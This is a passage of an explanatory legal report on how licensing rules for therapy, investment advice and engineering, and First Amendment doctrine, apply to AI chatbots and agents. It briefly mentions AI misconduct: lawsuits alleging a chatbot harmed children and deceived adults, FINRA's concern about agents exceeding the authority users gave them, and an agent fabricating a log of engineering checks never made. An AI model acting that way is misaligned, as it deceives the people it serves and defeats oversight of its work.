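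The worry about definitions was justified, at least in the mental health part. The worry about consent is harder to understand, because the text the Senate passed did not require consent and expressly let mental health professionals use suitable AI tools with their own clients if they exercised due diligence. The committee had a stronger objection to the bill's effect on tools that companies sell directly to the public.

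### How the rules compare

The table applies the four tests of a checkable limit to the three kinds of rule.

| | Clear in advance | Decidable from records | Party to sanction | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Title rules** (AB 489, SB 1580, amended S7263) | Mostly, though "imply" leaves some doubt | Yes, from chats and advertising | Developers and deployers in California and Tennessee; operators in New York's bill | Little, mainly role-play and fiction |
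| **Mental health practice rules** (HB 1806, AB 406, H.816) | Yes for therapy apps, much less for general chatbots | Partly, because treatment and design can be disputed | Companies and professionals | Possibly effective treatment, and some ordinary comfort |
| **General practice rules** (original S7263, SB 640) | No, because they rely on existing definitions of practice | Only once someone has decided what counts as practice | Proprietors in New York; any person or entity in New Hampshire | Explanations of health, law and other subjects |

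Legislators can name a party to sanction in all three kinds of rules, but they have had much more difficulty defining the conduct. The mental health rules work reasonably well against a product marketed as a therapist, because an inspector can start with the app's description. An inspector would need to read many conversations to decide whether a general chatbot was providing therapy, and two reviewers might disagree about whether the breathing exercise counted.

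The penalties are also hard to predict, because a court might count every conversation as a violation or count the release of an app as one violation. In Nevada, the penalty for a single violation would be at most $15,000, which a large company could treat as a business expense. New York's amended bill avoids some of this uncertainty by setting the penalty per day.

States can also sue chatbot companies under consumer-protection laws, which can cover harmful conversations without requiring a judge to decide which profession the chatbot was practising. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

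New York has also regulated chatbots' behaviour without referring to licences. On 28 October Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and bans them in conversations with children under 18. The attorney general can sue developers for violations, and a court can order them to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

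## How do financial-advice rules apply to AI that recommends or trades?

In the United States, a company may use AI to recommend investments if it registers as an investment adviser and takes responsibility for the recommendations. Unlike a medical licence in California, this registration is open to companies, so regulators rarely have to ask whether the software itself is practising. The rules are much less settled for companies that haven't registered, such as the developer of a general chatbot or of an agent that trades in a customer's account.

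### Who counts as an investment adviser?

The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as a person or company that gives advice about securities, does so as a business and receives compensation for it. OpenAI could therefore be an adviser, but ChatGPT couldn't, because it is neither a person nor a company. Securities include shares, bonds and investment funds, so the Act covers advice on whether to sell Nvidia shares but not advice on paying off a credit card.

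Unlike many definitions of law practice, the Advisers Act doesn't require advice to be tailored to one client. It also covers advice given through publications, but excludes the publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation.

The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran an advisory firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC asked a court to stop him. The Supreme Court sided with Lowe because he offered the same commentary to every subscriber. He would keep that protection only while his dealings with subscribers stayed impersonal and didn't develop into an adviser-client relationship.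 Three justices would have decided the case on free-speech grounds instead.

The National Law Review lists three requirements for the exclusion. A publication must be genuine, meaning disinterested and free of promotional material; it must be impersonal; and it must appear regularly, not just when the market moves. The result is close to the one in the New York case on Norman Dacey's probate book, although in *Lowe* the personal element is a test for exclusion from the definition rather than inclusion in it.

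### A chatbot that can see the portfolio

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting American ChatGPT Pro subscribers connect their financial accounts to the chatbot. Quartz (2026) reports that it can read accounts at more than 12,000 institutions and analyse a user's balances, investments and debts, but can't move money.

Suppose a subscriber connects a brokerage account to ChatGPT and asks whether she holds too much of one technology stock. ChatGPT replies that she does and should sell half. That is advice about a security. Her subscription includes no separate fee for advice, but the SEC's staff has long treated any economic benefit as compensation. The hardest question is probably whether OpenAI is in the business of advising on securities. OpenAI can argue that it sells a general assistant that answers questions about shares along with everything else, but that argument weakened when it launched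 a finance product with a portfolio dashboard.

OpenAI would also struggle to claim the publisher's exclusion, because ChatGPT writes the reply for one person, based on her holdings, and nobody else receives it. A disclaimer wouldn't change that, because regulators and courts look at the substance of the communication. Terms.Law, a legal information site, warns that calling personalised instructions to buy and sell "educational only" doesn't make them education.

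The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* argues that the chatbot resembles an adviser without owing a duty to act in the user's best interest. But the Investment Advisers Act imposes a fiduciary duty on every firm that meets its definition of an adviser, including one that wrongly failed to register, so a court that found OpenAI to be an adviser could also find that it had owed the duty all along.

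A developer that only supplies a model to an adviser is further from the client. *ChatGPT Is My Investment Adviser*, an analysis by the law firm Stradley Ronon, asks whether such a developer might also be an adviser, or whether its product is more like the calculating tools that have traditionally fallen outside the definition. The SEC raised a similar question in June 2022 about companies that supply indexes, model portfolios and prices, but it didn't mention AI.

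### Why robo-advisers are lawful

A robo-adviser asks a client online for details such as age, savings and tolerance for losses, then recommends a portfolio and often manages it. The firm behind it meets all three elements, so it registers. The firm then owes clients the same duties of care and loyalty as one that employs human advisers, although the software itself holds no licence and takes no exam.

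In 2016 the Massachusetts securities regulator said that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to meet a fiduciary's obligations. The SEC's staff took a more accommodating view in 2017. Under its guidance, as summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI for IAs* (2024), robo-advisers had to explain themselves properly to clients, collect enough information to give suitable advice, and adopt a compliance programme suited to an automated service. The guidance applied the existing Act to robo-advisers rather than creating a separate regime.

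Advisers that manage less than $100 million generally register with states, but a new online adviser can have clients in every state while managing very little money. The SEC's "internet adviser exemption" lets such a firm register with the SEC instead. Despite the name, firms that use it must still register.

The SEC (2024) tightened the exemption, effective 8 July 2024. To qualify, a firm must now run a working interactive website or app at all times and use it to give digital advice to more than one client on an ongoing basis. Software must generate the advice from information the client supplies. The SEC also removed an allowance that let firms advise a few clients by other means. An examiner can check most of these requirements by opening the website and looking at the client list, but these checks don't measure the quality of the advice.

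Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, has applied the same arrangement to a language model. Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the short summary that advisers must give retail clients, names a limited liability company as the registered adviser, and that company accepts the duty to act in the client's best interest. The registration documents don't support the announcement by Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, that Coinbase had registered "the AI agent itself" as an investment adviser.

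According to the form, the model recommends trades in digital assets, shares and derivatives, and the client decides whether to make them. The firm doesn't monitor clients' accounts, but it reviews the model's output periodically, at intervals the form doesn't specify, to see whether the recommendations still fit the programme's stated objectives. The firm doesn't charge for the advice, but Coinbase's affiliates may earn revenue when clients trade and share that revenue with the firm. The form discloses that this gives the firm an incentive to steer clients towards those affiliates.

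In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of this kind when they used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour in a way that put the firm's interests first. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Coinbase Advisors still has to disclose its conflicts and put clients first under the older duties, but there is no specific rule on how it should test a model for bias towards trades that profit the firm.

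### Who is the adviser when an agent trades?

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a registered broker, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The agent may place orders without the customer approving each one, but it can trade only with the money in that account. The customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, according to The Information, or roughly one for every 400 Robinhood customers.

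Robinhood tells customers that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and isn't responsible for their losses. The disclaimer matters because a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest, while a broker that only carries out the customer's order has fewer duties. The customer needs no licence to invest her own money. The remaining party the rules might cover is the agent's developer, which may have sold her only a general model.

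How the rules apply should depend largely on what the customer asked the agent to do. Robinhood suggests that a customer might have an agent buy oversold stocks and sell them when their prices return to the average. If she sets the thresholds herself, the agent is carrying out her strategy, much as a standing order would. If she deposits $5,000 and tells the agent to make it grow, the agent chooses the investments. A human who chose investments this way for pay would normally be an investment adviser with discretion over the account. The courts that considered Ziinet and LegalZoom drew a similar distinction between copying a customer's choices and making them.

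Records showing who chose an AI agent's trades may already exist. Robinhood says its support team can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent then did. A regulator could use the same records, although they wouldn't settle whether the developer was in the advice business.

Coinbase offers both arrangements. Its registered adviser reviews a model that leaves the trading to the client. The Defiant reports that Coinbase also has a service that lets outside systems such as ChatGPT or Claude trade in a separate sub-account within limits set by the user. These agents may trade without any registered adviser behind them, so the added power to trade doesn't bring greater duties.

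In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two senior Democrats on House financial subcommittees, and several colleagues asked the SEC when an AI agent or its developer must register, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any obligations. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all buy or sell at once. They asked for answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, found no public reply by 13 August.

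The SEC's staff had given a partial answer in April, but only about broker registration for cryptoasset securities. It said it wouldn't object if certain companies that met 12 conditions offered software for preparing trades without registering as brokers. *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that the software may not exercise discretion and that the staff's position doesn't cover recommending investments or routing orders. *SEC Outlines Time-Limited Path Forward for Crypto User Interface Providers*, by Katten, another law firm, emphasises that users must set their own parameters and make their own decisions. An agent told to make $5,000 grow would fail that condition. This wouldn't prove that its developer was a broker, because the staff only described when it wouldn't object to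 a company operating unregistered.

### What regulators have told registered firms

SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he rejected the idea that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime and promised not to dictate which models firms use. His principle is clear enough for registered advisers, but it doesn't help a chatbot developer decide whether to register as one.

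Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division responsible for advisers and funds, has been more open about the gaps. In January 2026 he said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was discussing how advisers vote their clients' shares, so the remark doesn't clearly apply to trading agents. The next month he suggested that fund companies could offer investors AI agents trained on fund documents. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that he left open whether such tools would count as advice or need registration, and who would be responsible for wrong answers. According to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026), he invited companies to ask for pilot programmes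 or no-action letters, in which the staff says it won't recommend enforcement.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its December 2025 annual oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert listed those risks, which include agents exceeding the authority a user meant to give them and reasoning in so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. He said firms were beginning to explore agents that execute trades, among other types. The post created no new requirements but reminded brokers that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology they use.

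InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reported in November that SEC examiners had begun asking firms how they train staff to use AI and how they supervise that use. The SEC routinely examines only registered firms, so an unregistered AI developer would not normally receive such a request.

### Britain's and Australia's middle categories

Britain and Australia both regulate a category between plain information and fully personal advice. In April 2026 Britain introduced "targeted support", which authorised firms may offer with permission from the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator. A firm defines a group of customers with shared characteristics, such as people with large cash savings and no investments, and prepares a suggestion suitable for that group. It doesn't have to assess each customer's full circumstances, but it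 must make clear that it hasn't.

An auditor can check this fairly well because the firm must define its groups and suggestions in advance. The approach suits a program that sorts customers by a few facts. It is a poorer fit for a chatbot that keeps asking questions, because each answer moves the chatbot's output closer to a personal recommendation, which requires a different permission. Germany's Federal Court reasoned similarly about Smartlaw's contract generator.

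Australia's Corporations Act divides advice on financial products into general and personal advice. Advice is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. Both kinds normally require a licence, so Australia regulates general advice more tightly than the United States regulates impersonal newsletters. A provider of general advice must warn the client that it hasn't considered their circumstances. A provider of personal advice to a retail client must act in the client's best interests.

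In 2021 the High Court of Australia held that Westpac, a large bank, had given customers personal advice even though its staff had told them it was general. The staff had telephoned customers to encourage them to move their retirement savings into Westpac accounts, asked about their aims, and used the answers to persuade them. A chatbot user who types in his salary and debts before asking what to buy would have at least as good a reason as Westpac's customers to think the answer was based on them.

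### Is registration easier to check than advice?

A registration requirement is easier to check than a definition of advice, because anyone can look up an adviser in the SEC's public database and examiners can demand its records. But this helps only once it is clear that a firm must register, which depends on the definition of advice. OpenAI's position depends on the same kind of question about personal advice that the courts struggled with in *Janson* and *Reynoso*.

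Registration makes mistakes about the definition of investment advice less serious. A company that strays into investment advice can register, keep its product and accept the duties, as Coinbase did, whereas a chatbot company that strays into medicine in California can't fix the problem by obtaining a medical licence. The option to register gives companies less reason to make their models refuse every question about shares, and it lets regulators read the definition broadly without shutting down useful services. A small developer may find compliance harder to afford than Coinbase does.

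The SEC's cases against registered firms suggest that the firms' records are useful. In 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that kept part of clients' money in cash. The SEC found that Schwab's own analyses had shown this would leave clients worse off in most market conditions, and that the firm hadn't told them. That evidence was in the company's files, and clients could not have found it by looking at their recommended portfolios. In 2024 another adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 after making false claims, including that it was the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled without admitting wrongdoing. Both cases concerned what the firms had told clients, which is easier to prove than bad advice.

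The SEC could require a company that offers a trading agent to the public for pay to register if the agent has discretion, meaning that it chooses the securities and places the orders without the customer's approval. The SEC could check order logs for approvals, and could usually tell from the customer's instructions who chose the securities. The rule would not cover a chatbot that persuades someone to put her savings into one stock but leaves her to place the order.

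## What does an engineer's seal require when AI did the work?

An engineer who seals a design must have directed and supervised the work behind it, whether a junior colleague or an AI agent did the calculations. The seal is a stamp or digital mark that identifies the engineer, and permit offices often can't accept structural plans without one. Engineering law therefore limits AI mainly when somebody submits a document, whereas Pennsylvania's medical board had to seek out a conversation.

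### A broad definition and a fine over traffic lights

NCEES, the national council of state engineering boards, publishes a template for state statutes. The template, the *Model Law* (2023), defines engineering as "any service or creative work requiring engineering education, training, and experience" in applying engineering principles and interpreting data, if the work could affect public health, safety or welfare. The definition covers the design of buildings, machines, products and systems, along with studies and specifications. Anyone who claims to be a professional engineer also counts as practising engineering.

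The definition is partly circular because it describes engineering as work that needs an engineer's training. A board can apply broad wording very widely, as Oregon's did when it fined Mats Järlström $500 over some mathematics about traffic lights.

Järlström's wife had received a ticket from a red-light camera in 2013. He had trained in electronics in Sweden but had no Oregon engineering licence. He studied the standard formula for the length of a yellow light, which adds the driver's reaction time to v/2a, where v is the car's speed and a its braking rate. At 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second), with a one-second reaction and braking at 10 feet per second squared, the formula gives 3.2 seconds. It assumes that a driver who is too close to stop continues at full speed. A driver who slows down to turn needs more time, so Järlström worked out a longer interval. He sent his analysis to officials,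 including the engineering board, and called himself an engineer.

The board treated both Järlström's analysis and his use of the word "engineer" as violations. He sued, and the state admitted violating his free-speech rights. In *Järlström v. Aldridge* (2018), a federal magistrate judge stopped the board from applying the practice law to his traffic-light arguments and ruled that Oregon couldn't reserve the bare word "engineer" for licence holders. In 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers, which publishes guidance on signal timing, recommended a formula that allows for turning cars, much as Järlström had proposed. A drone company later lost a similar challenge to North Carolina's surveying law in *360 Virtual Drone v. Ritter*.

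By the Oregon board's reasoning, a company might be practising engineering whenever its chatbot checked a driver's calculations about a yellow light. Someone reading the definition would have had little reason to expect that, and the board used it against a correction that the profession later accepted.

### Design work that needs no seal

Much engineering falls outside licensing law because most states exempt at least some of the design work that manufacturers' employees do on their company's products. Texas, for example, exempts employees who design the products their company makes. A car's brakes can therefore go on sale without an engineer's seal, although federal safety rules and product-liability law still apply. Licensing law is unlikely to stop a manufacturer from giving some of this exempt work to an AI agent.

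The Model Law's exemption clause doesn't mention manufacturing. NCEES's *Approved Model Law Revisions* (2023) moved a separate provision on engineered products and systems into the definition of practice. But each state legislature decides how much of the Model Law to adopt.

Buildings get closer attention because the public uses them and a local authority usually has to issue a permit, but some still don't need an engineer. In Texas, an engineer is responsible for a building's engineering plans unless a statutory exemption applies, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 1001.0031*.

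### What the engineer must direct, check and record

An engineer may seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work. The Model Law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". Unlicensed subordinates may help, but they can't make final designs or decisions, and a licensed engineer must verify their work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets "responsible charge" strictly. Its *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, and either to make the engineering decisions or to supervise the people who make them. Someone who took no part in the design can't gain responsible charge by reviewing the finished drawings.

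North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS, explains what this means for AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Suppose an engineer there wants an AI agent to produce the structural calculations for a one-storey shop. She must already be competent in structural design, because the guidelines tell engineers not to use AI for work they couldn't otherwise do. She decides how the building will carry its loads and which building code, soil report and snow load to use. As the agent works, she reviews its intermediate results and changes or rejects them where necessary.

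She must also verify the data she gives the agent and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". For a single roof beam, this takes a few minutes. If a beam of length L carries a uniform load w, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8. Suppose the beam is 20 feet long and supports a 10-foot-wide strip of roof that weighs 15 pounds per square foot. The agent assumes a snow load of 20 pounds per square foot, but the local code requires 40. The agent's load is 350 pounds per foot and its bending moment is 17,500 pound-feet. The correct figures are 550 and 27,500. The agent's arithmetic is right, so an engineer who rechecked only the arithmetic would not notice that the beam is designed for less than two-thirds of the bending it should resist.

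The guidelines require the engineer to be able to reproduce a result, but not to produce a complete second design. She could presumably reproduce it with conventional structural software. The requirement could still rule out an unusual design that an agent had optimised and no engineer could follow, even if the design were better.

Her file should include the data she supplied, the agent's outputs, the calculations and drawings, her assessment of the tool and how she validated the results. According to the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024), she can give the client an unsealed preliminary version if she marks it "not for construction". She then has to apply the final seal herself. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a model rule requiring a digital signature to be "under the sole control of the individual using it", so she shouldn't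 give the agent her signing credentials.

### When sealing the calculations would be unlawful

Suppose instead that an AI company sells the finished calculations and pays an engineer to read and seal them. Under the Model Law, a board can fine her or revoke her licence for sealing documents that she neither prepared nor had under her responsible charge. On NSPE's interpretation, even a thorough review wouldn't count as responsible charge, because she joined after the design was complete.

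The company may be breaking the law too. Oklahoma forbids unlicensed persons to perform engineering work "to subsequently have it signed and sealed" by a licensed engineer. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, Utah lets an engineer seal another licensed engineer's plans after a thorough review. An AI agent has no licence, so the engineer would have to argue that she prepared the plans herself with a tool, or that the agent was a supervised "subordinate" or "drafter".

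The company has a lawful route, similar to the one Garfield.Law took in England. Under the Model Law, a firm that offers engineering services needs a certificate of authorisation and a managing agent, who is a licensed engineer responsible for the firm's engineering work in the state. An engineer can't be the managing agent for two firms. An occasional or part-time consultant doesn't qualify unless she is also an officer or owner, so the company would find it hard to pay an engineer just for the use of her name.

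### What engineering bodies have said about AI

Engineering bodies broadly agree that AI is a tool and that the licence holder answers for the result, but they differ on how involved the licence holder must be. In November 2024 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors concluded in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* that existing rules were adequate, and told engineers to review AI outputs for completeness and accuracy. It didn't ask that engineers be able to reproduce the outputs, but North Carolina did eight months later.

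In a position statement on AI adopted in 2025, NCEES tells engineers to check AI outputs independently and to document methods, data sources and assumptions. It also encourages state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. The statement isn't binding by itself. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed it on to licence holders in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and noted that Idaho hadn't adopted it into law or rule.

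None of the motions for NCEES's 2026 annual meeting dealt with the use of AI in professional practice. One motion would define a seal as representing that the engineer is "in responsible control of the sealed document". The Model Law now defines a seal only as a symbol, image or list of information. The new wording would make the seal's meaning clearer, but it introduces the term "responsible control" when the law already defines "responsible charge".

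Provincial and territorial bodies regulate engineers in Canada, and Engineers Canada is their national organisation. PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports the "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI, according to its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026).

NSPE wants not only engineers who use AI, but also people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety, to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would cover many software developers who have never needed a licence. NSPE also has a working group studying how AI agents affect engineers' obligations, according to its *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026).

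### Why it helps to have someone check the credential

A licensing limit is much easier to enforce when an institution checks for a credential before it accepts the work. Under FindLaw's *Texas Occupations Code* (2024), for example, officials who enforce laws affecting engineering may accept a plan only if an engineer prepared it, "as evidenced by the engineer's seal". The Model Law similarly makes it unlawful for a recorder of deeds to file a land survey without a surveyor's signature and seal.

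The official who receives the plans checks for the seal and can refuse unsealed plans before construction starts. The official doesn't have to define engineering or find out whether AI did the work. The check works the same way for every AI model, including one that a foreign company runs or that the applicant downloaded, so the state doesn't need to find the model's developer.

Pharmacies provide a similar check on medicine. A chatbot can recommend an antibiotic, but American pharmacies require a valid prescription to dispense it. Court clerks provide a weaker check, because people may represent themselves. Federal courts require a signature on every filing, but Graciela Dela Torre could sign her own motions even if ChatGPT had drafted them. When the law requires an engineer for a building, the owner can't sign the plans instead.

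Legislators could make the permit office's check more precise by specifying which structures need which kind of engineer. Another 2026 NCEES motion proposed defining "significant structure" for states that want to reserve some designs for structural engineers. The definition includes occupied buildings of four or more storeys, structures over 100 feet high and bridge spans longer than 300 feet. An official can check these criteria from the drawings.

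The check does not protect anyone who bypasses the institution. If a homeowner asks a chatbot whether a wall is holding up her roof and then knocks the wall down without a permit, no official sees the advice.

### A signature is not a review

A seal shows the permit office which engineer has accepted responsibility, but not how well she reviewed the work. According to the Texas Attorney General's *RQ-0426-GA*, a municipal building officer may rely on the seal as assurance that an engineer prepared the plan and tried to comply with the applicable requirements. Many building departments also review plans themselves, but they can't tell from the seal on the shop's calculations whether the engineer spent two days on them or two minutes.

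In the NSPE ethics case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer used AI to draft a report and a set of groundwater infrastructure plans. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

NSPE's ethics board found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans. It accepted the engineer's checking of the report, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The engineer had started both documents by giving client information to AI software, so the board's different conclusions depended largely on how carefully the engineer had checked each one, which the client couldn't have learned from the seal.

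The seal may not be genuine. NCBELS's *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025) reports an increase in unlicensed people fraudulently using engineers' seals and signatures, and NCEES has set up a working group on the problem. A permit office can reduce this risk by verifying digital signatures and looking up the engineer's licence, which is easier than judging the engineering.

When North Carolina's board doubts an engineer's review, it can inspect the records its guidelines call for. But an agent that can produce structural calculations can also write a convincing log of checks that nobody made. The board could learn more by interviewing the engineer, who under the guidelines should be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. If she can't explain why she chose a snow load of 40 pounds per square foot, she probably didn't direct the work. An interview takes an expert's time, though,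 and boards usually have little reason to hold one until somebody complains or something fails.

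## Do free-speech and federal law let states enforce these limits?

States can probably require a licence for acts such as prescribing a drug or filing in court for a client, and can punish most false claims to hold one. Their power to forbid tailored advice is much less certain, because advice consists of words and the First Amendment protects speech. This uncertainty matters a great deal for chatbots, whose output is almost all words.

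Judges apply tests of different strictness to laws that affect speech. Under rational-basis review, the state needs only a reasonable link between the law and a legitimate aim, and it nearly always wins. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and the state rarely wins. This test generally applies to laws that restrict speech because of its topic or message. Courts are most hostile to laws that favour one opinion on a topic over another.

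### The rise and fall of "professional speech"

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court majority avoided the constitutional question by deciding that Christopher Lowe's newsletters fell outside the Advisers Act. Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, would have ruled for Lowe under the First Amendment. He thought someone practises a profession when he handles a client's affairs personally and exercises judgment based on that client's needs and circumstances. In White's view, the state may license such work, and any effect on speech is incidental. Without that personal connection, he thought courts should treat a licensing rule like any other law that restricts speech. He didn't choose a level of scrutiny, because he thought a total ban on the newsletters would be unconstitutional even if they were commercial speech, which gets less protection.

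White's opinion wasn't binding, but several appeal courts later treated "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. According to a presentation by the law firm Ward and Smith (2026), the Supreme Court rejected that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which crisis pregnancy centres won five to four against California's attorney general. California had required licensed centres to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court held that the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, so it didn't have to decide whether the strict test applied.

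Under *NIFLA*, states can more easily regulate professionals' speech when they require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech or regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. California had also required unlicensed centres to say in their advertising that they were unlicensed, but the Court blocked that disclosure rule as unjustified and unduly burdensome. A state that requires chatbots to carry long disclaimers might therefore have to show that they address a real problem.

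### A drone map and a debt form

The appeal courts then had to decide what counted as conduct. Michael Jones, a self-taught drone pilot, wanted to sell North Carolina customers aerial maps they could use to measure distances and volumes. The state's surveying board told him he needed a surveyor's licence, which for someone with his schooling required at least seven years' experience under a licensed surveyor.

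In *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, Judge Wynn (2024) held for the Fourth Circuit that the board was regulating conduct. He considered whether the work had economic, legal, health or safety consequences, whether the speech took place in public, and whether the state was trying to suppress unpopular views. Jones's maps were private and expressed no opinion, but a mistake in one could be expensive. Wynn cited a case where a court ordered part of a condominium removed because it crossed a boundary by 13.2 inches.

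The Fourth Circuit therefore applied a relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needed a substantial interest and a reasonable fit but no specific evidence. Other appeal courts have reviewed rules about professional conduct under the rational-basis test, which is even easier for states to pass. Wynn relied partly on *Capital Associated Industries v. Stein* (2019), in which his court upheld North Carolina's ban on corporations practising law. The ban stopped a trade association from giving its members legal help through a call centre, even if an attorney answered the phone. An AI company that sells legal advice would be in much the same position.

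The Second Circuit reached a different conclusion about legal advice in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). Upsolve wanted to train non-lawyers, including a South Bronx pastor, to advise people sued over debts on how to complete a one-page form. New York argued that it was regulating conduct, because an adviser applies legal knowledge to a client's facts before speaking. The court disagreed, because an adviser who worked out the answer but never shared it would break no law.

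New York was therefore regulating speech, but the court held that its rules were content-neutral because they covered advice to creditors and debtors alike, whatever the advice was. Intermediate scrutiny applied, and on 6 March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan held that the rules met that standard. In his opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he noted that Upsolve could publish its whole training guide, including its advice on when to raise each defence, but could not apply the guide to one person's case. The Supreme Court declined on 30 March to hear Upsolve's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026).

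Kaplan also called Upsolve's promise of reliable advice "beside the point," because the state may regulate the general activity without assessing each adviser. By that reasoning, an AI company couldn't defeat a licensing law just by showing that its chatbot was accurate.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* calls the Second Circuit's approach "a distinction without a difference" that would let states suppress speech on any topic they license. Its criticism of the word "neutral" has merit, because a judge must know that a conversation is about a lawsuit before applying the rule. The court answered that New York lets anyone discuss law in general and has no preferred view about what a client should be told.

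### What *Chiles* changed

The U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for states to classify speech as conduct in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), decided the day after it refused Upsolve's appeal. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking. A 2019 state law forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a client's identity or gender transition. The lower courts viewed the law as a regulation of treatment and applied rational-basis review.

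Eight justices disagreed, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that Colorado was regulating Chiles's speech and favouring one viewpoint, which required a stricter test than rational-basis review or intermediate scrutiny. The Court sent the case back without applying that test itself. The ruling covered only her talk therapy, and she hadn't challenged the ban on physical methods.

Gorsuch also narrowed the exception for conduct. He wrote that it covers speech closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, such as offering contraband for sale. It also covers laws that restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, so a ban on outdoor fires can apply to someone who burns a flag in protest. A law that mostly regulates conduct doesn't fall within the exception when the state applies it to speech alone.

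Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision "dramatically shrinks" the power of states and professions to limit what practitioners may say. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, feared that treatments consisting only of speech might become effectively impossible to regulate. She may prove right about some rules on the content of treatment, but a requirement to hold a licence is different. Justice Gorsuch noted that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications, and that a state's interest in qualifications doesn't automatically let it dictate a professional's opinions. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, said that laws regulating the content of medical speech without favouring a viewpoint might face a less demanding test.

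*Chiles* weakens the reasoning in the drone case. Wynn asked what the surveying law was mainly aimed at, whereas Gorsuch asked in *Chiles* whether the law restricted speech in the case at hand. The Supreme Court nevertheless refused Jones's appeal on 20 April, along with a similar one from California. Suderman (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, the law firm behind both appeals, described the customers as willing buyers of photographs and information. MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026) reports that Jones asked the justices in May to reconsider in light of *Chiles*. MGM Law reads the refusal as a sign that the Court hesitates to apply the First Amendment to licensing statutes. The refusal is weak evidence of this, because the Court declines most appeals without giving reasons.

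In June 2026, a federal trial court applied *Chiles* to an ordinary licensing requirement. Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist licensed in Virginia, wanted to treat clients in Washington, DC, by video. The court held in *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* that requiring her to get a DC licence violated the First Amendment. The judge used intermediate scrutiny and found that the District hadn't adequately explained why an experienced, licensed counsellor needed a second licence, according to NASW's *Federal Court Applies Chiles v. Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge*.

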